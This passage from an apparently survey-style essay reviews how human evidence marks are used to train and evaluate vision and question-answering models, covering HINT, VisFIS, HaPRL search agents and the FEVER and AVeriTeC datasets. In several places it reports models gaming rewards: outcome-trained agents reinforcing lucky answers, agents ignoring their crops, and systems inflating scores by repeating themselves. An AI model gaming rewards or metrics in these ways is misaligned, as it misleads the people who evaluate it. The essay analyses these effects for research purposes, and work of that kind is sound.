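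Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all these losses work by weakening the model's reliance on the answer frequencies it has learned. The other two columns support this conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 to 14 points, though a model that had learned to use the picture properly should still do well on them. On VQA v2, where the answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, every version did worse than the baseline.

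Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement in accuracy on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%, while also continuing to train on the ordinary questions without maps. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with maps, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily.

The gains on VQA-CP also came almost entirely from yes/no questions. The baseline scored 41.1% on these questions, worse than guessing, because "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" was more common in the test. HINT scored 65.2% with human marks and 66.9% with random regions. Accuracy on counting questions, which require a model to find things in the picture, stayed between 11% and 14% regardless of the training.

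### Did the human marks do anything?

Training on human marks changed which questions the model got right but not how many, so the effect doesn't show in the overall scores. Two HINT models trained on different kinds of random regions were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of questions, but a model trained on human marks agreed with them on only about 91%.

On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0% with human marks, 46.4% with irrelevant regions and 45.1% with random ones, against a baseline of 47.2%. For HINT, the differences were less than one percentage point. SCR's results weakly suggest that the content of the marks helped on these questions, where the frequencies mattered less, but Shrestha and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the overall scores.

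They also measured how often a correct answer rested on the wrong part of the picture, meaning that the most influential region was outside the three that people had found most relevant. With human marks, this happened for 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's. The figures were higher for the wrong-marks versions, so the human marks improved grounding somewhat.

Both percentages call for caution because the measure ranks regions by the same kind of gradient that the training adjusted, so part of the improvement may be superficial. The measure also treats every unmarked region as a bad reason for an answer. One test question was whether people were playing tennis or volleyball. If the annotator had sharpened the racket and a model answered from the lines on the court, the measure would count this as a failure even though the lines are valid evidence.

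The control somewhat eases the concern that training on human marks penalises the use of other valid evidence. A model trained to favour irrelevant regions did as well on VQA-CP as one trained to favour relevant ones, so the loss evidently did not stop it from using the evidence it was supposed to neglect. This weak effect also makes HINT and SCR poor tests of what would happen if a model did rely on the regions humans marked.

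### A loss that random marks could not satisfy

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) started from the failed control and tried to make better use of the human marks. They added four terms to the usual loss. The first trains the model to answer correctly when it is given only the marked regions, and the second trains it to give low-confidence answers when it is given only the unmarked ones. The third pushes the attribution scores of unmarked regions towards zero. The fourth rewards similarity between the attribution scores and the human marks, as HINT does.

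Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact marks. GQA has real photographs, but software wrote its questions from descriptions of the objects in them, so software can also work out which objects matter. Only VQA-HAT uses the maps that people made by sharpening blurred photographs. For VQA-HAT, they left the yes/no and number questions out of the reported results, which excluded the question type that had produced most of the earlier gains.

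The table gives UpDn's accuracy on test questions with shifted answer frequencies. The "random hiding" baseline trains the model to answer with a different random selection of regions hidden each time.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
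| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS passed the control that HINT and SCR had failed. When trained with random marks, it did worse on all three datasets than a model trained on answers alone. HINT and SCR improved accuracy little here, as Shrestha's account would predict.

Real marks can outperform random ones more easily with this loss than with HINT's, though. With random marks, the first term trains the model to answer questions after hiding the objects they ask about, and it hides the same objects every time. That could do harm even if good marks helped little. The appendix to *VisFIS* tests the terms separately on CLEVR-XAI by randomising the marks for one term at a time. Random marks in the first term cut accuracy from 43.78% to 36.70%. In the fourth term, the one closest to HINT, they cut it to 39.58%, so the content of the marks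 mattered there too. In the third term, they did no harm.

The comparison with random hiding is a fairer measure of what the marks contributed. They added 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI and about 1.9 on VQA-HAT, where each score has a margin of error of more than a point. The benefit was largest where a program had produced complete marks and smaller where people had made them. It was also smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model already trained on a large collection of images and text, whose score rose only from 73.76% to 74.83% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions.

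VisFIS also penalises the use of unmarked evidence more directly than HINT does. Like the confidence term in REFER, its second term would train the model to be unsure of the bananas' colour when only the right-hand bunch was visible. This is harmless if the marks cover all the valid evidence. On VQA-HAT, it might have weakened the model's ability to answer from unmarked evidence. Ying and colleagues would have recorded this as an improvement, because they measured the model's confidence when only the unmarked regions were visible and counted low confidence as a success.

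### When agreement with people means something

Across their CLEVR-XAI models, Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy and how closely its explanations resembled people's (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). Earlier work had assumed that models with more humanlike explanations are more accurate. They then sorted four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was. An explanation counted as faithful if the model's confidence stayed the same when it was given only the high-scoring regions, or fell when those regions were removed.

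Among the most faithful explanations, the model's accuracy was higher when the explanation agreed more with the human attention map, at about 90% for the greatest agreement and about 12.5% for the least. Among the least faithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relation to accuracy. In one example, an unfaithful explanation highlighted the same food as the human map, but the model wrongly called the food a hot dog.

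So an explanation that matches the human marks is little reason to trust an answer until someone has checked that the explanation reflects what the model used. It is less certain that a match justifies trust after that check. Ying and colleagues caution that the link between matching the marks and answering correctly may not be causal, and an easy question with one obvious object could produce both. The link does hold on VQA-HAT, though sometimes more weakly, which suggests that models relying on unmarked regions of real photographs were not often using good alternative evidence.

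Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of "right reasons" can predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. Using familiar data, they measured each model's accuracy with only the marked regions visible, its confidence with only the unmarked regions visible, and how much its answers changed when unmarked regions changed. Ordinary accuracy on the same data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on unfamiliar data. Adding the three measures did not improve the prediction (0.852). VisFIS improved these measures considerably, but a developer choosing between models would have done as well by looking at ordinary accuracy.

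The shifted tests may partly explain this. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that models can take shortcuts on those tests too, which obscures how accuracy relates to using the right regions.

### Marks that pointed at the wrong objects

Another possible reason human marks did no better than random ones in 2020 is that many of them were wrong by the time they reached the model. An annotator marks a place in a photograph, but a model like UpDn receives a list of detected objects, and the detector makes mistakes. If the detector misclassifies a cow as a horse, a mark on the cow trains the model to answer "cow" from the features of a horse.

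In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the detected objects contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the GQA questions they trained on. The usual procedure also matched marks to objects by location alone, so it labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only 2.6 had the right content.

They corrected the training data by adding the missing information and matching marks to objects by content. They then tested on shifted questions for which the detector had correctly identified the relevant objects. VisFIS's advantage over its baseline grew from 1.7 points to 6.3, and HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Even training the attention weights directly, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless, gained 3.6 points.

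These results make the 2020 control a weaker reason to dismiss the whole approach. But software generated the GQA marks, and when Reich and Schultz tried the same corrections on the human maps of VQA-HAT, they found no consistent benefit. They point out that VQA-HAT's photographs have labels for only 80 kinds of object and that its questions often require common sense, so it is less clear which objects are relevant.

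### Attention supervision in 2025 and 2026

Recent work of this kind often avoids human marking. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) trains image classifiers on attention maps that a vision-language model produces from prompts such as "a photo of a digit". *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses segmentation masks, which outline an object in a picture. Its loss is the average attention outside the mask minus the average attention inside it.

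A mask shows where the object is, without any human judgment about which part of it identifies the class. A classifier that could recognise a breed of dog from its ears alone would still reduce this loss by spreading its attention over the whole dog. Hundal and colleagues chose this deliberately because they believed reliable decisions should draw on the entire object.

They tested six models on breast ultrasound scans and pictures of pets and flowers. Attention changed far more than accuracy. For one model on the pet pictures, the overlap between attention and mask rose from 10.8% to 67.2%, while accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.2%. For another, overlap rose from 7.9% to 79.9% and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%, a difference within the usual variation between runs. Average accuracy improved in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, often by less than a point.

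What the models rely on seems to have changed too. When Hundal and colleagues removed pixels in order, starting with those that had the most attention, the confidence of CAMAL's models fell faster than that of models trained without masks.

Hundal and colleagues compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with training on regions chosen by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neither comparison used deliberately wrong marks, but the CLIP regions partly served that purpose because they were often fragmentary or in the wrong place. The attention of models trained on them overlapped with the masks by only 2% to 13%, yet CAMAL was more accurate than these models in just half of the 18 combinations. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better attention. Training on random masks, or on masks from other pictures, would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on marking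 the right place. HaPRL recently ran a similar control with mismatched search records, which lowered accuracy.

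## Visual search agents rewarded against records of human search

A visual search agent answers questions about photographs that are too large for it to see in full detail. It looks at a shrunken copy, picks an area to enlarge, looks at the result and repeats until it is ready to answer. Marked evidence can matter more for these agents than for models trained on attention maps. Those models always received the whole picture, but a search agent never sees an area in detail if training discourages it from looking there.

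HaPRL, which grades such agents against records of human searches, is the strongest recent result in favour of human marks.

### What the agent does and how the judge grades it

An agent in these experiments has six rounds of cropping, and the software shrinks every image the agent sees to a million pixels or fewer. In one test question, the agent must give the colour of a small flag beside a road. Agents that answered wrongly had enlarged a more conspicuous flagpole and reported the colours there.

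Chen and colleagues collected human searches for 1,104 training questions. A single annotator searched each photograph at full resolution and drew a box around the evidence, taking about a minute and a half per question. The written record of each search lists where the annotator looked in each round and what was there. It leaves out aimless movement but keeps the false starts.

The agent never sees these records. It makes eight attempts at each question, and one judge checks the answers. For each correct attempt, a second judge gives scores between 0 and 1 on five dimensions:

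- **Target (T):** whether the search pursued what the question asked about
- **Evidence (E):** whether the views obtained support the answer
- **Progress (P):** whether successive crops added information
- **Tool use (U):** whether the crops were valid and sensibly sized
- **Communication (C):** whether the reasoning was concise and tied to what was visible

The weights depend on the type of question. When the task is to read some text, the reward is

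correct × (0.15T + 0.40E + 0.20P + 0.15U + 0.10C)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with half marks for evidence and full marks for everything else earns 0.8.

The second judge receives the original photograph, a text version of the agent's search and the human record, but not the enlarged crops. It therefore has to infer what the agent saw from the coordinates and the agent's description. An agent that confidently described something its crop did not show might still score well.

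### How much of the gain was recovery

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, answering without crops | 40.07 |
| After initial fine-tuning | 31.36 |
| Then outcome reward only | 33.98 |
| Then a bonus for each crop of a new area | 35.72 |
| Then the judge, with no record | 36.41 |
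| Then a reward for covering the annotator's final box | 38.61 |
| Then the judge, with a search path written by an AI model | 39.85 |
| Then the judge, with the human record (HaPRL) | 44.26 |
| Then the judge, with a record from another question | 28.63 |

HaPRL beat the outcome reward by 10.28 points, but the outcome-trained agent was a weak baseline because it did worse than the original model. The decline began with the initial fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL-4B did not reliably write crop commands in the required format, so Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 6,000 example searches. This taught it the format but lowered its accuracy by almost nine points.

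Most of that loss was avoidable. A gentler fine-tuning recipe kept all 7,267 examples, ignored turns beyond the sixth round, and made two passes through the data instead of five. Accuracy after fine-tuning was then 39.84%, although changing three things at once makes it impossible to tell which of them had caused the loss. Further training from this model reached 43.15% with the outcome reward and 49.02% with HaPRL. The advantage of HaPRL shrank to 5.87 points, so the other 4.41 points of its earlier advantage came from recovering accuracy lost in the first fine-tuning.

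A gain of nearly six points from 28 hours of one person's time is still impressive. On the three other models, HaPRL's advantage was between 2.48 and 6.34 points. But the comparisons in the table all start from the damaged version of the model with the largest advantage, so the gaps between rewards might be smaller elsewhere.

The scores also apply only under a tight image-size limit of one million pixels. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the same Qwen model scored 80.1% on HR-Bench 4K, one of the six benchmarks, with or without cropping, while the HaPRL agent scored 56.50%. The limit probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two studies differ in other ways.

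### Human records first, answers later

Chen and colleagues also tried using the records only at the start of training. They trained one agent on 400 questions with HaPRL and another on the same questions with the outcome reward, and the agents reached accuracies of 36.63% and 32.63%, respectively. Both agents then trained on 600 more questions with the outcome reward alone. The HaPRL agent gained 6.13 points and the other gained 0.91. Over three repetitions the average gains were 5.83 and 0.88 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

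This is mildly reassuring about whether the agent could still search in ways the annotator did not. In the second stage, any search that led to the right answer earned full reward, even if it was unlike the annotator's. If the first stage had left the agent unable to search in other ways, it might have had less room to improve in the second. Plausibly, the records taught the agent to search competently, which gave the outcome reward better attempts to reinforce.

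The experiment does not show that the first stage needed human records, because no agent began with the judge alone or with AI-written paths. Both agents also started from the damaged model, so the early HaPRL training may partly have repaired that damage. One of the paper's tables may also be mislabeled, because on five of the six benchmarks, the first-stage HaPRL scores, reported for one pass through the data, match to two decimal places the scores reported elsewhere for three passes on 400 questions.

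### Records from other questions

HINT and SCR did as well with random regions as with human ones, but the content of the human records matters in HaPRL. With the wrong records, its agent scored almost eight points lower than an agent whose judge had no record, and lower than it had before reinforcement learning.

When a record was mismatched, the judge probably marked down good searches that did not fit it and accidentally marked up some worse ones. Chen and colleagues say that a mismatched record pushes the agent towards a search that suited a different photograph. That can't be quite right, because the agent never sees the record and so cannot learn that search from it.

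This result is less reassuring than it first appears, because the judge had the photograph and the question and could have disregarded the irrelevant record. If it had graded as it did with no record, accuracy would have been around 36%. Instead, the judge seems to have let the record override the photograph, and it may do the same when a record is relevant but incomplete.

However, a mismatched record usually points to nothing useful, so it is not an alternative route. Suppose a question asks for a bakery's name, which is painted on both the shop sign and a van parked outside, and the annotator read the sign. A direct test would compare the judge's scores for two equally efficient searches, one ending at the sign and the other at the van. Chen and colleagues did not run this test, and their benchmarks would rarely expose the problem either, because many of the questions concern a single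 small object that appears in only one place.

### Does the record prescribe a route?

Chen and colleagues maintain that a record does not dictate the agent's route, and the reward formula does leave room for other searches.

Other parts of the paper suggest a stricter judge. In discussing its experiments, it says that the reward takes from a record "the order in which regions were worth visiting". It also offers an explanation for why AI-written paths worked less well than human records. The AI model wrote its paths knowing the answer, so they go straight to the target. An agent that sensibly checks two places first will look inefficient beside such a path, whereas a human record contains false starts of its own. If this is right, the judge does penalise agents for departing from the reference, and an agent that reads the van could lose marks for the same reason. (Removing the false starts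 from the human records and retraining would test the explanation.)

In an experiment with noise, altering 10% of the annotator's recorded pauses and movements lowered performance by 2.52 points, even though the condensed text is supposed to leave out movements that don't matter. The judge may therefore be sensitive to fairly small details of the record, although the experiment was apparently run only once.

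The effect of a lower score depends on the agent's other attempts. Suppose the judge gives 0.85 to searches that end at the sign and 0.80 to one that ends at the van. If four of the eight attempts are wrong, three use the sign and one uses the van, the group-relative advantage is about +1.03 for the sign and +0.91 for the van, so training encourages both. If all eight are correct and only one uses the van, training strongly discourages the van search, as it did the lone passage B attempt in the bridge example. Multiplying by correctness therefore helps keep training from discouraging unusual but correct searches on hard questions, where some attempts fail, but not on easy ones.

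Rewards that compare crops with a marked box are more restrictive. *HaPRL*'s own version, which rewarded covering the annotator's final box, would give a crop of the van no reward unless it also included the sign. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) relaxes this a little by having people draw several nested boxes for each question and rewarding a match with any of them. The agent then has some freedom over how closely it crops, but little over where it crops. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), which also rewards overlap, acknowledges that the score does not directly evaluate how the agent interprets the image it gets back.

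### Who judged the searches

Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome reward makes searching worse even as answers improve, which they call reward hacking. On the hardest benchmark, the outcome-trained agent's accuracy rose from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the average quality score of the searches behind its correct answers fell from 71.54 to 65.56.

The percentages fit a benchmark of 106 questions, which would mean the comparison is based on seven correct answers before training and nine after. The agent may not have answered the same questions correctly both times, and if it starts solving harder ones, it may well need messier searches. Across all six benchmarks, the outcome reward left the average quality score almost unchanged, at 82.08 compared with 81.99, while HaPRL raised it to 84.77.

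The appendix describes only one judge of search quality, the fixed Qwen3-VL-30B model that supplied HaPRL's training reward. If the same model also scored the final searches, a higher score would show that HaPRL had learned to produce searches that this model rates highly, but not necessarily that it searched better. Human records exist only for the training questions, so the judge presumably scored the test searches without them. The accuracy results are less open to this problem, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on how the judge rates the search.

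*CodeV* (2025) uses a more independent check: GPT-4o judges whether each crop shows what the question asked about. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites a finding that only about half of correct answers came with such a crop, which supports the complaint that outcome rewards reinforce lucky answers. But the check treats a crop without the expected object as a sign of a shortcut, so it could also fail an agent that read the bakery's name from the van.

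Neither kind of score shows that the answer depended on the crop. Wang and colleagues tested for this dependence in six other agents by replacing every crop with a random piece of the same photograph. On V\*, another of the six benchmarks, the agent DeepEyes scored 83.3% with real crops and 83.8% with random ones, so it evidently was not using the crops. Mini-o3, whose example searches HaPRL imitates in its initial fine-tuning, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of the drop occurred because Mini-o3 detected that the crops were wrong and requested more until it reached its limit, but its accuracy stayed well below normal when the researchers forced it to answer.

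Wang and colleagues also measured how much more each real crop increased the model's preference for the right answer than a random crop did. This measure resembles the answer-support rewards tried with long documents, and it would credit a crop of the van as readily as one of the sign. For Mini-o3, 29% of crops made almost no difference, compared with 81% for DeepEyes.

HaPRL's agents may resemble Mini-o3 more than DeepEyes because of how their training starts. Nobody appears to have run the test on them, though it would be worth doing. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that recent work has found that most gains from this kind of reinforcement learning come from the model's own ability, not from the images its tools return.

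### Paying a model to attend to the right region

Several methods from 2026 reward attention inside a model that sees the whole picture and makes no crops. Their marks mostly come from software. None of the three methods below was tested by removing the marked region from test pictures to see whether the trained model's answers changed.

*Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop models from neglecting the picture during long reasoning. A vision-language model that was given the correct answer drew boxes around the evidence, and people corrected its mistakes. Besides correctness, the model being trained is rewarded for mentioning objects and attributes visible in the picture, sustaining attention to the picture until the end, and directing that attention to the boxes, and it can earn all three of these added rewards even when its answer is wrong.

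Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller of their two models scored 54.8% with only a correctness reward, 57.6% with the full reward, and 55.5% with the box term removed. The boxes seem to have helped, but the researchers did not test random or mismatched ones. Attention to the boxes increased, but they measured this with the same last-layer attention that the reward acts on. In the sentiment classifiers, training changed this kind of attention but barely changed the model's reliance on words.

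*Faithful-MR1* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the model relies on the marked regions, because it hides them during training. Gemini-3-Flash drew the boxes around these regions, again knowing the answer, and was told to mark only what was needed to verify it. The first stage trains a special marker, placed before the reasoning, to put about 80% of its attention inside the boxes. In the second stage, the software blanks out the boxes and finds the words in the model's response whose probabilities change. A correct response earns a bonus if those words attend to the picture more than twice as strongly as the other words.

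The boxes influence which responses get this bonus, even though it does not require attention to them. In the bananas example, suppose only the left bunch has a box and the model names the colour by looking at the right bunch. Blanking out the left bunch would barely affect the word "yellow", so the method could treat that word as independent of the picture. Strong attention from "yellow" to the right bunch would then count against getting the bonus.

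On the larger model, average accuracy was 48.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 49.2% with the marker added, and 51.3% with both the marker and the bonus. But in tests on the smaller model, tripling the weight on the marker's attention or multiplying the weight on the bonus by ten made answers less consistent across variations of a problem than setting that weight to zero.

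*Faithful-MR1* also reports that the model made better use of the facts it read from pictures, but Gemini-3-Flash judged this by reading the responses. The result on DynaMath, which pairs each question with ten different versions of the picture, is more convincing. The model got 26.8% of questions right in all ten versions, up from 22.2% with a correctness reward. A model that ignored the picture would struggle to get all ten right, though better mathematics could also have contributed to the gain.

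Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, use a plain overlap reward. They take the region of the picture that receives the most attention and compute

½ × (overlap / attended area + overlap / marked area)

A model that attends only to the unmarked bunch of bananas scores zero. The total reward includes half of this score, whether or not the answer is right. The boxes come from existing datasets for visual search and for detecting objects in drone photographs, so many of them show where an object is but don't record anyone's judgement about what justifies an answer.

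Including the attended area discourages the model from attending to everything. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), the source of these boxes, describes a model that learned to list box after box to raise its recall and failed to give a final answer.

Adding the overlap reward raised average accuracy across ten tasks from 62.0% to 63.4%, but the entire gain came from one task, matching parts of objects with similar functions, where accuracy rose from 20.8% to 36.9%. The average over the other nine fell slightly, from 66.6% to 66.3%. Accuracy also fell on two tasks where finding the right object should matter most, from 84.3% to 82.2% on V\* and from 50.8% to 45.1% on object localisation. Each version was trained only once, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues measured whether attention fell inside the right boxes, but on a model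 that had not yet been through this stage of training.

All three methods fix in advance where the model should look. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) object that this restricts how the model can reason, although other ways of reasoning may also lead to the answer. Their method instead lets the model choose where to look. Software finds the objects mentioned in the model's reasoning, and the reward is higher when the model attends to them. For example, if the reasoning mentions the bananas on the right, the model gets a higher reward for attending to those bananas.

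In a comparison with earlier methods on 25 benchmarks, the model averaged 64.3%. A model trained to attend to boxes drawn by people averaged 63.6%, one trained on boxes chosen with GPT's help 62.9%, and one with no attention reward 63.5%. Human boxes thus added almost nothing on average, and letting the model choose where to attend added a little. Rewarding attention to the centre of the picture, where human boxes tend to be, did not beat the baselines, so the gain probably didn't come from attending to the centre alone.

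The method was less successful at changing where the model directed its attention. After training, the model's reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, which are easier to attend to. When Berger and colleagues gave the old and new models identical text, attention to the mentioned objects had not increased in the two parts of the network that determined the reward, though it had risen slightly across the rest of their layer. Most of the extra reward came from the model describing what it already attended to.

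## Question-answering datasets whose lists of supporting evidence are incomplete

Studies of images rarely measure how much valid evidence annotators leave unmarked, so the second bunch of bananas and the bakery's van were invented examples. Text datasets provide real examples and some numbers. In several of them, a model must give both an answer and the sentences that support it, and researchers have rechecked some of these datasets for evidence the annotators missed.

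### Questions meant to need two passages

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions from crowd workers. For most of these questions, a worker saw the opening paragraphs of two linked Wikipedia articles, wrote a question meant to require both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer.

In the paper's example, a member of the band Mother Love Bone died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and the question is which band he had been in before. The worker marked two sentences about an album by the band Malfunkshun and three about Mother Love Bone. The two Malfunkshun sentences mention that the band's singer, Andrew Wood, was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990, so a reader could answer "Malfunkshun" from them alone, assuming that Mother Love Bone had not lost another member. The other three mostly confirm the answer.

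Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the questions needed only one of the two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found many more. They tested people on 200 chained questions, where one paragraph identifies something and the other gives the answer about it. Graduate students saw the paragraph containing the answer and eight irrelevant ones, but not the other paragraph the question was based on. Their answers were scored by F1, which measures how much the words of the given answer overlap with those of the correct one. They scored 82.06, about five points below the 87.37 scored by a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

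Min and colleagues then sorted 100 chained questions by whether one paragraph was enough to answer them, and why. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Eight involved only one step, and 26 contained more information than a reader needs. One of these 26 asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had a single founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary.

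A further 35 were answerable only because the irrelevant paragraphs were such weak competition. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in Congo was established to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. Since no other paragraph is about an animal, a reader can give the right answer without finding out what the reserve protects. (The remaining 4 questions had faulty answers.)

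The students' high score is therefore a poor measure of how often one paragraph justifies the answer. By this count, one paragraph justified the answer for about a third of the questions, and for another third it only made the answer easy to guess.

Yang and colleagues also trained their model on the marks, teaching it to predict the marked sentences and answer the question at the same time. This raised its F1 from 56.19 to 58.28. Every test question in this experiment came with both of the original paragraphs, so the gain doesn't show whether the training made the model worse at using other evidence.

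### What FEVER's annotators missed

FEVER, the fact-checking dataset on which Carton and colleagues tested rationales, allows a claim to have several alternative sets of evidence. Each set is a minimal group of sentences that together support or refute the claim. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering facts from Wikipedia. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and selected evidence for the claims they labelled supported or refuted.

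A system gets credit if its verdict is right and it finds one complete set of evidence that the annotators listed. If they had listed passages A and B about the harbour bridge as separate sets, a system could use either. If they had listed only passage A, a correct verdict based on passage B would score zero.

The lists had large gaps. Thorne and colleagues had advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. For 1% of the data, they also asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence, with no suggested time limit. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of this evidence. Their precision was 95.42%, so nearly everything they marked was valid. Some of the evidence they missed was trivial. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films.

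These gaps affected how systems scored. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their own system's predictions that had counted as wrong. In 274 of them, the verdict was right and the prediction counted as wrong only because of its evidence. In 210 of the 961 (21.85%), the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed, though some of these predictions may not have deserved credit because their verdicts may also have been wrong.

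A competition later that year brought in evidence from 23 teams. Volunteers then checked what the systems had retrieved for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). They also found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that could be settled using Wikipedia. The official answers to those claims were wrong because evidence was missing, so even a reward based only on the answer would have penalised a model for answering correctly. The organisers favoured claims that many systems had failed, so these problems are probably less common in the dataset as a whole.

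Valid evidence missing from the lists directly lowered the best systems' scores only modestly. The winner gave the right verdict on 68.21% of claims and received full credit on 64.21%, so, leaving aside claims with faulty labels, it can have lost at most four points to missing evidence. For another team, the gap between the two figures was almost ten points.

The gaps can also affect training. The winning team trained a network to select evidence, using the listed sentences as positive examples and all other sentences as negative ones. Any valid sentence that the annotators had missed became a negative example. Such sentences may have been too rare among the negative examples to do much harm. The team won, but the competition would have been a poor test for this harm because it graded systems against lists made in the same way.

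### Scoring evidence from the open web

FEVER's annotators worked only with the introductions of Wikipedia articles, but the open web offers many more ways to check a claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Annotators followed the fact-checkers' articles and recorded the evidence as a series of questions and answers. Another annotator then gave a verdict after seeing only the claim and this series. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, and the claim was removed if they also disagreed.

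This procedure tests whether the evidence is sufficient, but not whether other evidence would also be sufficient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One annotator might record that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries in 2016, while another records that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both facts could help establish the same verdict, although the second would have to be combined with figures for other countries.

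The scoring method matches each reference question and answer with one the system produced and measures how similar the wording is. If the average similarity is below 0.25, the system gets no credit for its verdict. When a second group of annotators found evidence for 100 of the claims, the two groups agreed fairly well on the verdicts, but the similarity of their evidence averaged only 0.22, below the 0.25 threshold. Many of the low scores came from using different sources or wording equivalent questions differently.

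The researchers' baseline system scored 0.21, almost the same as the human annotators, but its low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence than theirs were. The measure could therefore barely distinguish a person who chose different but valid evidence from a weak system that chose wrong evidence.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition using this dataset, in which participants rated 278 sets of retrieved evidence on five-point scales. About 36% of the sets covered little or none of the reference evidence, but only about 11% were in the bottom two grades for relevance to the claim. So at least a quarter of the sets were reasonably relevant but shared little with the reference evidence. Some of these may not have been sufficient to settle the claim, so the figure does not measure how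 many sets were valid alternatives.

The official evidence score had almost no correlation with the ratings for coverage (0.005) or relevance (0.008). One system scored well because its wording was similar to the reference, although its figures contradicted it. Systems could also raise their scores by repeating themselves. When the organisers included two extra copies of each of the baseline's questions, its evidence score rose by two points.

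Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed a score that gives some credit to other routes:

score = ½ × F + ½ × p

F combines precision and recall, as LongRLVR's reward does, but it weights them equally and uses individual facts instead of passages. A language model checks which facts in the retrieved evidence the reference supports, and which facts in the reference the retrieved evidence supports. The other term, p, is the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct verdict after reading the claim and the retrieved evidence. This probability doesn't depend on whether anyone listed that evidence.

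One of their examples is the claim that Nigeria is the fifth largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. The reference ranks the country seventh, while a system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both sources refute the claim, but comparing their facts produces a mismatch, which p can partly offset. Conversely, for a claim about health spending in Scotland, the retrieved evidence closely resembled the reference but supported the claim, while the reference did not.

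In the harbour bridge example, passage B would have an F of zero and a p close to one, so it would score about 0.5. That is better than the zero it would get under FEVER's rule, but only half credit for a complete justification.

Akhtar and colleagues compared the scores with people's judgements of whether the retrieved evidence led to the same verdict as the reference. On AVeriTeC, their score correlated with these judgements at 0.500, compared with −0.029 for the old measure. Using p alone gave 0.487, so comparing the evidence with the reference added very little here. They kept the comparison because a model that predicts verdicts can be right for bad reasons, such as matching words in the claim and the evidence.

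The way a model has to report its evidence can also make it seem worse at finding evidence than it is. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested six vision-language models on questions about long documents. The models identified at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence when they had to give the coordinates of the relevant regions, but between 25.9% and 46.9% when they could quote the text and let software locate it. The quality of their answers changed little. Many of their apparent failures to find the marked evidence were therefore errors in reporting its location.

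### Recording more than one route

The most direct remedy is to list more of the valid evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that their measure could easily handle several reference sets by comparing a system's evidence with each one and keeping the best score, but finding those sets is difficult.

*R4C* (2019) describes a way for crowd workers to add derivations, which explain the reasoning behind an answer, to existing reading comprehension datasets. The scoring compares a system's derivation with several reference derivations for the same question. This should make the score less sensitive to one worker's choices, but the reference derivations may all use the same evidence. If every worker reasons from passage A, a system that reasons from passage B still matches none of them.

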